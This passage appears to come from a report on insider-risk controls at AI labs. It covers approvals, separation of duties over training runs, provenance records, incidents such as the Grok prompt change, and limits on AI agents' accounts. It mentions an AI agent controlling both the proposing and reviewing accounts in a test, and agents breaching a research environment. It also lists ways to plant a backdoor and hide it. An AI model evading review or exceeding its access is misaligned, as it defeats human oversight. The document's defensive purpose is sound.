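1. **Disable the old key immediately.** The owner reports the loss, and the lab accepts the report with a single factor, such as a password. Disabling a key by mistake costs somebody a few hours, while leaving a stolen one active could cost the lab its weights.
2. **Call back on a known number.** The help desk hangs up and calls the number in the staff directory. It ignores any number that the caller offers, or that somebody has changed in the past month.
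3. **Check the person.** The owner brings an identity document to an office, where security staff compare their face with the photograph from enrolment. If the owner is traveling, a manager who works with them closely can confirm the loss in a call that the manager starts, but the owner regains access to the weights only after an in-person check.
4. **Get a second approval.** The software assigns an approver from outside the owner's team, so that no help-desk worker can issue a key alone.
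5. **Notify the owner.** The system sends a message to every address on file, with a simple way to object.
6. **Wait 24 hours.** The new key works for email and other ordinary tasks straight away, but it can't open the weights or approve anything until the next day.

If one step fails, another can still stop the attacker. An attacker who has taken over the owner's phone number can answer the call but must still appear before security staff in person. A bribed help-desk worker still needs the second approver. If both of those people make a mistake, the real owner has a day to see the message and object. The procedure must apply to executives too, because posing as an important person with an urgent request is an obvious tactic for an attacker.

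The delay takes up little staff time. Suppose that 100 people have this kind of access and each loses a key once every two years. The lab then handles 50 recoveries a year. If each recovery takes a full working day from the owner and an hour each from a help-desk worker, a security officer and an approver, the total is about 69 working days, or roughly 0.3% of the 22,000 days that 100 people work in a year. The true figure is probably lower, since the owner can do other work while waiting.

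A day's wait hardly matters to a researcher writing a paper, but it could be expensive if the only approver on shift loses a key while a training run is failing. In that case, the lab should let a deputy take over rather than shorten the wait.

Spare keys prevent most account recoveries. Temoshok and colleagues recommend that people keep at least two separate ways to log in. If everyone registers two hardware keys on their first day, and people still have the spare after nine out of ten losses, the lab would handle 5 recoveries a year instead of 50. But a spare in a desk drawer is easy to lend, so the lab should keep spares in a safe that records who opens it.

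## Making the second approval a real check

A hardware key can show whose login approved a request, but not whether the owner checked anything first. The US military faced this problem long before AI labs did, and its nuclear safety rules specify what the second person must be able to do.

### The second person on a missile crew

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific rule makes an exception. Both "must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures" in the task and must understand its safety and security requirements. A trustworthy colleague who doesn't understand the task therefore can't be the second person.

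The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) adds conditions for forming a team. A lab applies none of them if it accepts an approval from whoever is online. A supervisor must verify that each member knows the task's safety requirements, has completed the training, and can promptly detect a wrong step. Two people who hold only interim certification can't work as a pair, and neither can a guard at the entrance and someone inside. Anyone who notices an unauthorized act must act immediately to stop it, then report it.

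The rules allow one of the two officers in a launch control center to sleep during a shift. But both must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act at riskier times, such as when the container of launch authenticators is unlocked, the blast door is not secured, or most kinds of visitor are inside. A lab could similarly save its approvers' attention for requests that move the weights or change who can access them.

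Crews have broken even this limited rule. In May 2013, a maintenance worker at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana found the deputy crew commander asleep in a launch control center with the blast door open. According to CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules*, the worker reported it. The deputy first denied it, then confessed and said the crew commander had encouraged the lie. The Air Force docked the commander's pay and began a process that could end in discharge.

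A month earlier, an officer at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota had left the door open for a food delivery while the other officer slept (Fox 13, 2013). One of the two officers admitted doing the same a few times before without getting caught. The Air Force said that other safeguards had protected the missiles in both incidents.

Two qualified officers were on duty each time, so a duty roster would have shown nothing wrong. At Malmstrom, the senior officer's influence also made the junior officer less likely to tell the truth. The violation became known because someone outside the pair saw and reported it, which supports Google's suggestion of independent audits.

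### How an approval becomes empty

Suppose the researcher from the earlier example asks to copy a checkpoint to another cluster. The approver uses their own key on their own laptop, but may still approve without a real check for any of these reasons:

| Reason | What happens |
|---|---|
| Habit | The last 200 requests were fine, so the approver clicks before reading this one |
| Volume | Thirty requests are waiting, and the approver has a meeting in ten minutes |
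| Rank | The requester is a senior researcher who may later influence the approver's promotion |
| Urgency | A message warns that a training run will fail unless the copy starts now |
| False explanation | The ticket is real, but the evaluation it describes finished last week |
| Lack of knowledge | The approver can't tell whether this evaluation needs the full weights |

The log shows a valid approval from the correct person in every case, but the reasons need different remedies. Training can help an approver who doesn't know what an evaluation normally needs, but not one who has ten minutes to read thirty requests.

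### Two nurses checking one dose

The best measurements of how a second check works in practice come from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to verify certain medicines before a patient receives them. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes two studies by Westbrook's own team and argues that hospitals should stop requiring these checks.

In the first study, published in 2021, observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital and recorded 5,140 doses given to more than 1,500 children. The observers also noted how the nurses carried out each check. A reviewer who did not know whether anyone had double-checked a dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

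Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The second nurse was supposed to work through the steps without hearing the first nurse's answers. This happened for 36 doses (1%). For about 93%, the nurses completed a check, but one gave the other information, such as the name of the drug. The second nurse then knew what to expect and was more likely to see it.

The study found no significant link between these mandatory checks and fewer or less serious errors. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. The rates are high because the study counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except timing errors.

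This doesn't prove that the checks were useless. Only 231 of the doses that required a double-check didn't get a complete one, so the comparison is imprecise. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the results are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The 36 independent checks were also far too few to show whether independence helps.

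Nurses got better results when they chose to double-check. When policy made the check optional, they did it for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Those doses may have differed in other ways, but people may also check more carefully when they have a reason to doubt something.

The team's second study, published in 2026, tested independent checks directly. In simulated medication rounds with planted errors, 82 nurses checked sometimes alone and sometimes in independent pairs. The pairs caught 78% of the errors, compared with 66% for nurses checking alone. Only nurses with at least five years' experience caught more errors in pairs than alone.

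Nurses also tended to catch fewer errors as the first of two checkers than alone. Westbrook calls this social loafing, and it is the same problem as the shirking that Sagan expected among guards. Even so, the trial is more favorable to independent checks than Westbrook's article suggests, at least when the checkers are experienced. The practical objection is stronger, because nurses told the team that independent checks weren't feasible on a busy ward, and an ordinary second check already takes about six to nine minutes.

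Other research suggests that a completed check may not be careful. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses or doctors had made before two nurses began their double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and didn't notice the mistake. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of earlier studies, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, a missing second nurse and a belief that the risk is low among the main obstacles to checking.

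These obstacles probably apply to labs too, since approvers are busy and nearly every request they see is harmless. A lab could easily log near-perfect compliance while almost none of its checks are independent. But the case for abolishing mandatory checks doesn't apply to labs. A nurse who makes a mistake wants somebody to find it, and even a nurse working alone catches most errors. A dishonest requester is trying to get past the approver, so without an approver there may be nobody to stop them.

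### What happens in code review

Software companies usually ask a second developer to review a change before merging it into the main code. The reviewer, like a lab's second approver, has to judge a colleague's proposal on a screen.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review code containing two security flaws. One was sensitive information in an error message, and the other was a broken encryption method. One group got no special instructions, and another was told to look for security problems. Two more groups got the same instruction and a checklist, and one of these checklists was tailored to the flaws in the code.

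In a code review experiment, participants who had been asked to look for security problems were eight times more likely to find them. Checklists did not significantly improve on that, even when they were tailored to the flaws. A lab should therefore ask its approvers a specific question, such as "Should this much data go to this place?", before it spends months writing a long form. But participants reviewed code only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether the instruction would still work after someone had seen it hundreds of times.

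AI agents can make approvals even less meaningful. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 code changes that AI agents had proposed to public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. About 61% received no review. Of the rest, 59% were reviewed only by AI, 10% only by humans and 31% by both. Humans therefore reviewed about one in six of all the changes, and evaluated fewer, because the count includes comments like "thanks" and instructions to an AI agent. Many open-source projects don't require review, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a lab's approvers look at what they approve, but they do show that the number of reviews is a poor measure of human judgment.

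Bashi AI, a London startup that did require approval, is closer to a lab's situation. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the company, where Manji is the technical lead. Between October 3 and 16, 2026, people and agents merged 263 changes into its main code, excluding routine bot updates. Every change had an approval from an account other than the author's, but for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account.

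Some of those approvals relayed Manji's decisions, and others relied entirely on the agent's assessment. Manji kept no record of which were which. The company intended people to work this way, so nobody was trying to deceive anyone, but in practice the rule no longer required a second person. Requiring someone to touch the hardware key for each approval would involve a person again, although it couldn't make them read the request.

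Bashi AI's two other engineers said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside the change. That is a tiny sample, but the same approach makes sense for access requests. An approver who compares a researcher's reason with a ticket the same researcher wrote has only checked that the researcher is consistent. Asking the team that is supposed to receive the checkpoint would be a much better test.

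Developers also say they care about this kind of evidence. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written changes. Before approving one, they valued independent reasoning more than tests or explanations, and they were more likely to withhold approval while unsure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that reviewers resisted broad, poorly explained changes and wanted a clear human owner. These findings describe what people say they do, and the hospital study shows that practice can be very different.

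### The staged video call at Arup

In January 2024, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. According to Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*, the message concerned a confidential transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee put the suspicions aside.

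The employee then sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, about $25.6 million. A Hong Kong police officer, quoted by The Guardian (2024) before Arup's name was public, said the employee had made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts because the people on the call looked real. The fraud was discovered only when the employee contacted headquarters. According to the South China Morning Post, police had not seen a fake video conference used this way in the city before.

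According to Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*, Arup said none of its internal systems were compromised. The fraudsters didn't need to steal a login, because they had deceived a real employee about the request.

The same fraudsters controlled all the familiar faces on the call, so seeing several of them was no better confirmation than seeing one. A second approver who joined that call would probably have been fooled too. A call to headquarters later uncovered the fraud, and it could have prevented it if the employee had called before the first payment, using a number from the company directory. An approver who was not on the video call could also have asked the London finance office about the transaction.

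The 15 transfers averaged about HK$13.3 million, so someone reviewing them one by one would have seen only a fraction of the loss each time. Someone could likewise copy a 140-gigabyte model through 15 requests for about 10 gigabytes each. Approval software should therefore show the total a person or project has moved recently, as well as the amount in the current request.

### Designing the approver's job

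The approver should see what the command will do, in words that the software generates from the command itself. For the checkpoint request, the screen might read: "Copy the full weights of last night's checkpoint, 140 gigabytes, to the evaluation cluster. This team has moved 2 gigabytes in the past 30 days." If the requester's ticket mentions "a few test files", the mismatch is obvious. An engineer has to build this display and keep the names of storage locations up to date, which could take weeks. The lab must also protect the display from tampering, because an approver can't make a real decision based on a false description.

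The software should show this description first and reveal the requester's reason only after the approver has marked the action as expected, unusual or impossible to judge. An approver who marks it as unusual or impossible to judge must contact the team that will receive the data before approving. Withholding the reason is meant to prevent the priming that was so common among the nurses. The process adds perhaps half a minute to each request, and a bored approver could still mark everything as expected. Nobody appears to have tested the idea on access requests, so a lab should try it on one team before requiring it everywhere.

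Approvers should also come from another reporting line, so that the requester and the requester's manager have no say over their pay or promotion. But people from elsewhere in the company may know less about the work. A lawyer would be free to refuse a researcher's request but probably couldn't tell whether an evaluation needs the full weights. One solution, based on the Air Force's rules, is to qualify people for particular tasks. A lab could teach researchers on one team what normal requests from a neighboring team look like. Half a day of training every three months for 20 approvers would take 40 working days a year. New approvers should start with low-risk requests, because inexperienced nurses gained little from working in pairs.

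An approver must also be able to refuse without penalty. The software should make refusing as easy as approving, and managers shouldn't judge approvers by how quickly they clear requests. Appeals should go to the security team, so that a senior researcher can't simply call the approver. Refusals will delay some honest work. If approvers refuse 5 requests a day and each refusal takes up half an hour of a researcher's time, the lab loses two and a half hours a day. That loss is worth accepting if it means approvers will refuse when they are unsure.

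Urgent requests need their own rule because a credential thief can invent a deadline. An approver told there is no time to check should call the requester on a number from the staff directory and bring in another approver. If waiting would cause harm, the lab can use its emergency access, which the security team already monitors.

### Four hundred requests a day

None of this works if approvers have too much to read. Suppose a lab receives 400 requests a day, divides them equally among 20 approvers, and expects each request to take three minutes to review. Each approver then spends an hour a day on 20 requests. Together they spend 20 hours a day, equivalent to two and a half full-time jobs.

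An hour a day may be tolerable, but that figure holds only if requests arrive evenly and everybody is at work. If half of the requests arrive between 9 and 11 in the morning, five approvers have to review requests full time for those two hours. If they are also trying to do their own research, they will probably spend less time on each request. At 15 seconds per request, an approver could clear a day's share in five minutes, and the log would look the same as if they had checked each one carefully.

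A daily limit prevents one person from taking on the whole backlog, but it should leave some spare capacity. With a limit of 20 requests each, the lab can handle all 400 only when all 20 approvers are available. If four are away, 80 requests go unanswered. With a limit of 25, the remaining 16 can still handle all 400, and each spends 75 minutes. Once an approver reaches the limit, the software should assign the next request to someone else. If nobody is left, the request should wait.

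Reducing the number of requests is better than hiring more approvers. Suppose 300 of the 400 are routine copies between two clusters with the same access rules, and neither cluster lets data out. The lab could have software approve those and send the other 100 to people. Each approver would then have five requests a day and could spend 12 minutes on each within the original hour.

| Requests that people must approve | Per approver | Time for each, if approvers spend an hour a day |
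|---|---|---|
| 400 | 20 | 3 minutes |
| 200 | 10 | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 5 | 12 minutes |

A thief may try to make a theft look routine. The automatic rule must therefore be narrow, name the permitted clusters, and limit the total volume. Any change to the rule needs approval from two people who don't benefit from the change. A person should always review requests to move weights somewhere new, give someone new access, or alter the approval system.

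Approvers will rarely see a malicious request, even with a lighter workload. At 400 requests a day, the lab handles 100,000 in a year of 250 working days. If one request a year is malicious, the average approver will see one every 20 years. Removing the routine requests gives the approver more time to notice it but doesn't make it arrive any sooner. Few people can stay alert for 20 years for something they have never seen, so a lab should also plant occasional test requests for its approvers to find.

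## Dividing authority over a training run

Even a careful approver judges only one request at a time. Training a large model takes weeks and involves many people, and somebody can sabotage it without copying a single file. A lab therefore also has to divide the powers over the run itself, so that no one person can do damage and hide it. Seven powers matter most:

- changing the training data
- changing the code, including settings such as how strongly the model adjusts at each step
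- launching or stopping jobs
- altering evaluation settings, such as which tests the model takes and what counts as a pass
- releasing a checkpoint to another team or into a product
- granting access
- administering logs

### Which powers to keep apart

Seven powers make 21 pairs, two of which seem fairly safe for one person to hold. One is changing both data and code, if someone else has to review the changes. The other is launching jobs and altering evaluations, if that person can launch only approved code. Each of the other 19 pairs allows a recognizable abuse.

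| One power | Should not go with | What one person could do with both |
|---|---|---|
| Changing data or code | Launching jobs | Train the model on something nobody has reviewed |
| Changing data or code | Altering evaluation settings | Plant a backdoor and remove the test that would find it |
| Changing data or code | Releasing a checkpoint | Send out an altered model before anyone else tests it |
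| Altering evaluation settings | Releasing a checkpoint | Lower the pass mark and release a model that should have failed |
| Launching jobs | Releasing a checkpoint | Run an extra job and send out its checkpoint before anyone knows it exists |
| Granting access | Any other power | Let an accomplice in to do the other half of the job |
| Administering logs | Any other power | Misuse the other power and erase the record |

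Anyone who can grant access to themselves effectively holds all seven powers, so the software should refuse such grants outright.

A lab that follows the table needs at least five people for a run: one for data and code, one for jobs and evaluations, and one each for releases, access and logs. The last three can serve many runs at once, so a small research team doesn't have to supply them.

The rule about launching jobs is the most burdensome, because researchers work by changing code and running it to see what happens. If 50 researchers each start 20 small experiments a day, and a second person spends one minute on each launch, the lab loses almost 17 hours of work a day. It makes more sense to apply the whole table only to runs whose checkpoints might reach users or help train other models. Researchers can launch small experiments without a second person, on machines that can't reach the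 main run's data or checkpoints.

### Static and dynamic separation

A lab can enforce the table in two ways. Under static separation, nobody holds both roles. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both but can't use both on the same run.

The idea of separation of duty comes from David Clark and David Wilson. They argued in 1987 that businesses need different security rules from the military, and that dividing duties is central to preventing fraud and error. Nash and Poland pointed out in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990) that the 1987 paper describes only static separation of duty. They credit the terms "static" and "dynamic" to a later draft by Clark and Wilson.

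Their example is a purchasing department. A clerk enters an invoice, a purchasing officer checks that the goods arrived, and a supervisor authorizes payment. Under static separation, only clerks may enter invoices. In real offices, an idle officer helps enter the backlog of invoices but never verifies one they entered.

Nash and Poland proposed giving each invoice a label with a space for every step. When someone completes a step, the software writes their user ID in that step's space, and it blocks anyone whose ID is already on the label from completing another step. If a later change to the invoice makes an earlier check invalid, the software clears that check's space and someone has to redo the check.

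The same label would work for a training run. A researcher who changed the code for run 12 could not release a checkpoint from that run, but could release one from run 13. If someone changed the data after the evaluation, the software would void the evaluation and the lab would have to repeat it.

Dynamic separation is much easier to staff. Suppose a team of ten, each away 10% of the time, has to fill the five positions. If the lab permanently assigns two people to each position, at least one position is empty on about 1 day in 20. If anyone can fill any position, fewer than five people are available on only about 1 day in 6,800.

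This flexibility also makes it easier to borrow a login. Under static separation, a researcher who writes code and wants to release a checkpoint needs the login of one of the two people who handle releases. If each has a 2% chance of lending it, the researcher succeeds about 4% of the time. Under dynamic separation, any of nine colleagues will do, and the chance rises to 17%. In both cases, the software records two people when one person did both steps. If the software assigns the next step to a particular person, the chance falls to 2%.

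Dynamic separation gives someone who lent their login a way to find out that it was used on a run. If someone uses a colleague's login on run 12, the software adds the colleague's ID to the run's label and later blocks the colleague from taking another step on that run. The error message should show which step the colleague supposedly took and when, so that they can dispute it.

A reasonable compromise is to keep access and logs static, since those jobs suit specialists, and make the rest dynamic.

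Both kinds of separation can leave people stuck. Nash and Poland warned that at lunchtime the only available person authorized for a step may already have done an earlier one. If the rules make everyone wait, staff will break them, for example by "borrowing" passwords. They proposed that another authorized person redo the earlier step under their own name and take responsibility for it, which frees the first person to continue. An engineer who reviewed a code change and is now the only one who can launch the job could ask a second reviewer to take over the review, but this works only if the second reviewer actually reads the change.

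They also describe the RGL250, a sealed hand-held device for authorizing payments that may have been familiar to staff in several thousand bank offices. Officers from two separate teams had to approve each payment. The device could recognize up to twelve officers, but each day a manager activated only one or two from each team. With twelve officers registered, at least eight passwords were useless on any given day. A lab could likewise activate, each day, only a few of the people who release checkpoints.

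### Checking that the approved version ran

Dividing the roles achieves little if the code that runs differs from the reviewed code. To link the two, a lab needs provenance, a record of where a piece of software or a model came from and how it was made.

Under the top source level of SLSA, a standard for preventing software tampering, two trusted people must agree to every change to protected code. Their approval covers only one context, so a change approved for an experimental branch needs another review before it enters the main branch. A build service then turns the approved code into a runnable program. It also computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program does, and signs a record linking that digest to the approved version of the code. Before starting the job, the cluster checks the signature and confirms that the program's digest matches the one in the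 record.

The build service has to be harder to tamper with than a researcher's laptop. SLSA distinguishes three build levels. The first uses a plain provenance record, which mainly catches mistakes. The second uses a signed record from a hosted service to address tampering after the build, and the third uses a hardened service to address tampering during the build.

Training involves much more than code. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a signed record of a training run should contain. The right-hand column below gives an example of what each item could reveal.

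| What the record contains | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Versions and digests of the data, and the rules for sampling it | Somebody added or replaced training data |
| Version of the training code and its configuration | The job ran code that nobody had approved |
| Software libraries and base system | Somebody replaced a library the code depends on |
| Summary of settings, such as batch size and random seed | Somebody changed a setting at launch |
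| Type of chip and driver versions | The job ran on unexpected machines |
| Start and end times, and a checksum of the training log | Hours are missing, or somebody edited the log |
| Digest of the finished checkpoint | The file for release isn't the one that training produced |

Tan and colleagues propose a gate in front of each trusted system that would allow, block or quarantine a model depending on the evidence that comes with it. Their position paper includes a plan for testing the gate but no results yet. For *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built a prototype that records a model's history from training to deployment. They tried it on two example pipelines, using trusted hardware to make the records harder to forge. Neither paper shows that the approach works on a frontier-scale training run.

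At 1 gigabyte a second, computing the digest of a 140-gigabyte checkpoint takes less than two and a half minutes. Restarts are more of a nuisance, because engineers often stop a long run, change a setting and resume from the last checkpoint. Each restart needs its own record, starting with the digest of the checkpoint that the previous stretch produced. A run with 40 restarts then has 41 linked records, and if the digests don't match between one record and the next, somebody used a different file.

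*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns against treating a signed build record as proof of human authority or of safety. If a reviewer lent out their login, the record will have a valid signature under the wrong person's name. The record also doesn't show whether the training data is sound. Checking how a lab trained a model is "hollow without credible claims about the *data*", according to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025). A matching digest proves that the lab used the approved file, but somebody may have planted a backdoor in that file before the approval.

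### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, TikTok's owner ByteDance confirmed that in August it had dismissed an intern on its advertising technology team for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. According to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, the company said that its commercial projects, online services and large language models were unaffected.

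Social media posts had claimed that more than 8,000 chips were involved and that losses reached tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures "seriously exaggerated", according to Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, though the article's headline put the damage at $10 million.

ByteDance then sued the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. It alleged that the intern had tampered with the project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode (2024). The intern had repeatedly denied involvement. Mo and Goh (2024) cite a Chinese newspaper's account of an internal memo that alleged "code manipulation and unauthorized modifications".

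If an hour on one chip costs $2, $1.1 million pays for roughly 550,000 hours, or about 375 chips running continuously through June and July. That scale fits the company's version better than it fits the rumors, although the company also chose the $1.1 million figure.

None of these accounts explains how the alleged tampering got past the rest of the team, and none mentions a borrowed login. If the allegations are true, the project probably failed to separate changing code from launching jobs, the first row in the table of duties. Comparing digests at every launch could have exposed an unapproved change on the first day and saved the team weeks of searching for a fault. The project should also have run each person's jobs under separate permissions, so that one intern's code couldn't reach a colleague's run.

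### The change to Grok's instructions

The second case concerns a product already in use, not a training run. On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The company said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions the chatbot receives with each user's question.

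The statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, said that the "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented". It promised to publish the prompts, set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, and add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. It didn't say who made the change or how they avoided the review.

A similar change in February had got through differently. After users found that Grok had instructions to censor criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Newsday, 2025). According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed it. Within three months, xAI therefore seems to have had one change that reviewers missed and another that bypassed them. More careful reviewing would have helped only with the first.

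The servers that run Grok should refuse any prompt whose hash doesn't match an approved version. A lab can then leave an ordinary editing tool unguarded, because changes made there won't reach users without approval. Publishing prompts also helps, but outsiders can't tell whether the published text is in use. In July 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company what checks it had put in place.

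### Routes around the division of duties

Administrators can often switch off rules that everyone else has to follow. SLSA recommends that an administrator should need at least one other trusted person to delete anything from the code's history. It also treats a lapse in a control as a break in the record, so if an administrator turns off mandatory review for ten minutes and somebody changes the code in that time, the project can't claim continuous review across the gap. A lab should apply the same test to a training run and have someone check everything that changed during the gap before releasing a checkpoint.

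Most training work runs under service accounts, because jobs continue for weeks, including while people sleep. Anyone who can edit the software behind such an account can use its permissions without logging in as it. SLSA therefore says that no one person should be able to influence a trusted robot's identity or code. A lab should also give each job its own account, which can read only that job's approved data and write checkpoints to one place. If 200 jobs share an account, a person who controls one of them may be able to damage the other 199. Each account needs a named owner, so that someone notices when it behaves oddly or is no longer needed.

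**Contractors' systems** fall outside the lab's rules. A supplier may write training examples or build practice tasks on its own computers, where the lab can't see who edited what. It helps if the contract requires the supplier to divide duties, but the lab has to trust the supplier to comply. The lab can quarantine each delivery, record its digest, and have an employee who didn't order the data test a sample before anyone uses it. If one example in 1,000 is malicious, a random sample of 500 has about a 39% chance of containing one, and the tester still has to recognize it. Labs should therefore reserve the closest checks for suppliers whose data could change how a model behaves in dangerous situations.

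**Emergency access** is the hardest to restrict, since its whole purpose is to avoid waiting.

### An emergency procedure

The lab should first calculate the cost of waiting for a second person. If 10,000 chips each cost $2 an hour, an idle run wastes $20,000 an hour, so a ten-minute wait costs about $3,300, a small price for keeping the two-person rule. Emergency access should therefore begin only after the on-call engineer has tried the assigned approver and a replacement, and neither has answered.

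1. **Keep the scope narrow.** The engineer can pause the job, restart it from the last checkpoint, or go back to the last approved version of the code. Emergency access never covers releasing weights, granting access or changing logs.
2. **Send an alert immediately.** The security team and the person responsible for the run both get a message that the engineer can't turn off.
3. **Make it expire.** The access ends after an hour, and extending it takes a second person.
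4. **Have someone else review it.** By the end of the next working day, someone from another team compares the engineer's commands with the stated reason. Until then, the software blocks the release of any checkpoint from that run.

Sometimes the engineer can save the run only with new code. The lab can let the engineer use that code before review on machines that don't let data out, if it keeps the last checkpoint from before the change and treats everything afterwards as provisional. If a reviewer rejects the fix eight hours later, the lab loses eight hours of training, the same as if it had left the chips idle.

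Engineers should use emergency access under their own names. Some organizations keep an emergency password in an envelope, but then the log can't show who opened it. If a team needs emergency access every week, the lab should find out why and fix the ordinary route.

### AI agents as account holders

AI agents now write code, start experiments and read results at labs, so they need accounts. Letting an agent use a researcher's login is credential sharing, even if the researcher doesn't think of it that way. The agent gets all of the researcher's permissions, and anyone reading the log can't tell the researcher's decisions from the agent's.

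In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues for treating models like insiders, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He wants each model to have an identity, limited privileges and a tamper-proof record of its actions. In his view, the controls should sit outside the model, and no model should be responsible for verifying its own work.

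An agent's account should belong to one task, name the human who started the task, and expire when it ends. The agent can propose changes to data and code and start approved jobs up to a spending limit, but it should have none of the other powers on the list. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Says Cyber Defenders Need to Move at ‘Turbo Speed’* advises security teams to start agents with read-only access and widen it later, which would suit research agents too.

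Agents should have no power to approve anything. SLSA counts approvals only from trusted persons, whom it defines as human. An agent can still read a change first and point out problems, as long as a person then decides whether to approve it. WorkOS describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one agent controlled both the account that proposed a code change and the account of a supposedly independent reviewer. However, the human in charge of the project refused the change.

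For dynamic separation, the software should also treat an agent's actions as its owner's. Otherwise a researcher could have an agent change the code for run 12 and then personally release the checkpoint, and the label would show two different names. An older version of SLSA handles people with two accounts by mapping every account to a real person, and the same mapping works for agents. The mapping is harder when agents start other agents, so each new agent should inherit the original owner and never get more permissions than the agent that started it.

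These limits matter even if nobody intends harm. AI agents have already breached a research environment, and OpenAI tightened its defenses afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, writes that the company is designing systems so that a catastrophe would require several independent controls to fail at once. Controls are independent only if no single account can switch off more than one of them, and a lab should check this for its agents' accounts as well as its staff's.

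Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose that labs report how much AI-written code they merge without human review, whether models can increase their own access, and what part AI plays in approving training runs. They also ask for the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level of access. They would send the details about human insiders to regulators in confidence, since a published list of controls could help a dishonest employee. That is sensible, but the public would still have to trust that a regulator had read the report and knew what to look for.

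## Keeping logs that show who acted

Rules that divide duties rely on a record of who took each step, and investigators need the same record to work out how somebody got around the rules. Each entry has to identify the right person, which a login alone often can't do.

### What an entry should contain

An entry that reads "user 17 opened checkpoint" is little help if user 17 later denies it. A fuller entry for the checkpoint copy gives investigators several facts to compare:

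| Field | Example | What investigators can check |
|---|---|---|
| Person | User 17, with hardware key A | Whether the key was the original or a recent replacement |
| Device | User 17's managed laptop | Whether the login came from someone else's machine |
| Place | Office network, third floor | Whether user 17's badge opened a door that day |
| Exact action | Copied one named file to the evaluation cluster | Whether the action matched the request |
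| Data volume | 140 gigabytes | Whether more data moved than the approver agreed to |
| Reason | Ticket for an evaluation | Whether the evaluation took place |
| Approver | User 32, own key and laptop, 95 seconds on the screen | Whether the approver had time to read the request |

The device and place recorded in a log matter most when someone has borrowed a login. If the borrower has user 17's key and PIN, the log will show user 17's name, but probably not user 17's laptop and badge entry as well.

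The length of time an approval screen was open helps expose careless approvals, but only when it is short, because anyone can leave a screen open without reading it.

Entries like these take up little space. If a lab has 500,000 sessions a year and each produces 100 entries of 2 kilobytes, the total is 100 gigabytes, less than one 140-gigabyte checkpoint. Storage cost is therefore a poor reason to delete them early. Google discovered Ding's main uploads about 19 months after the first one, and only because it still had the logs. Two years seems a sensible minimum for keeping entries about model weights, approvals and changes to access.

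### When a complete log misleads

Even a complete log may not show who acted if people share an account. When ten people use one account, its name can't tell investigators which of them acted, or whether it was a former employee who still has the password. In April 2018 a former contractor for the education company Chegg abused a root credential, which gives full control of a system, and exposed the data of 40 million users. A list of cloud incidents on Ecosyste.ms describes the credential as "broadly shared".

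A borrowed login is worse in one respect, because it implicates a specific innocent person. If 50 of a lab's 500,000 sessions involve a borrowed login, the log shows the right person in 99.99% of sessions. But thieves have an unusually strong reason to borrow a login. If half of them do, the log shows the wrong person in half of the thefts, however accurate it is for everyday work.

Investigators should therefore treat the account name as a lead. Before accusing anyone, they should look for evidence independent of the login, such as camera footage, and ask the account's owner where they were at the time. If a lab can't get rid of a shared account, it can make people check it out under their own names, one at a time, so that the lab has a record of who held it and when.

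### The administrator who shortened the log

In December 2020 Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer, used his own administrative access to download gigabytes of his employer's confidential data. The Justice Department never named the employer, but SecurityWeek identifies it as Ubiquiti, a networking equipment maker.

Sharp altered the company's log retention policies to hide his actions, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. He also changed the names of session files to make coworkers appear responsible. Wiz's *Ubiquiti incident* adds that he set the storage that held the company's cloud audit logs to delete them automatically after one day.

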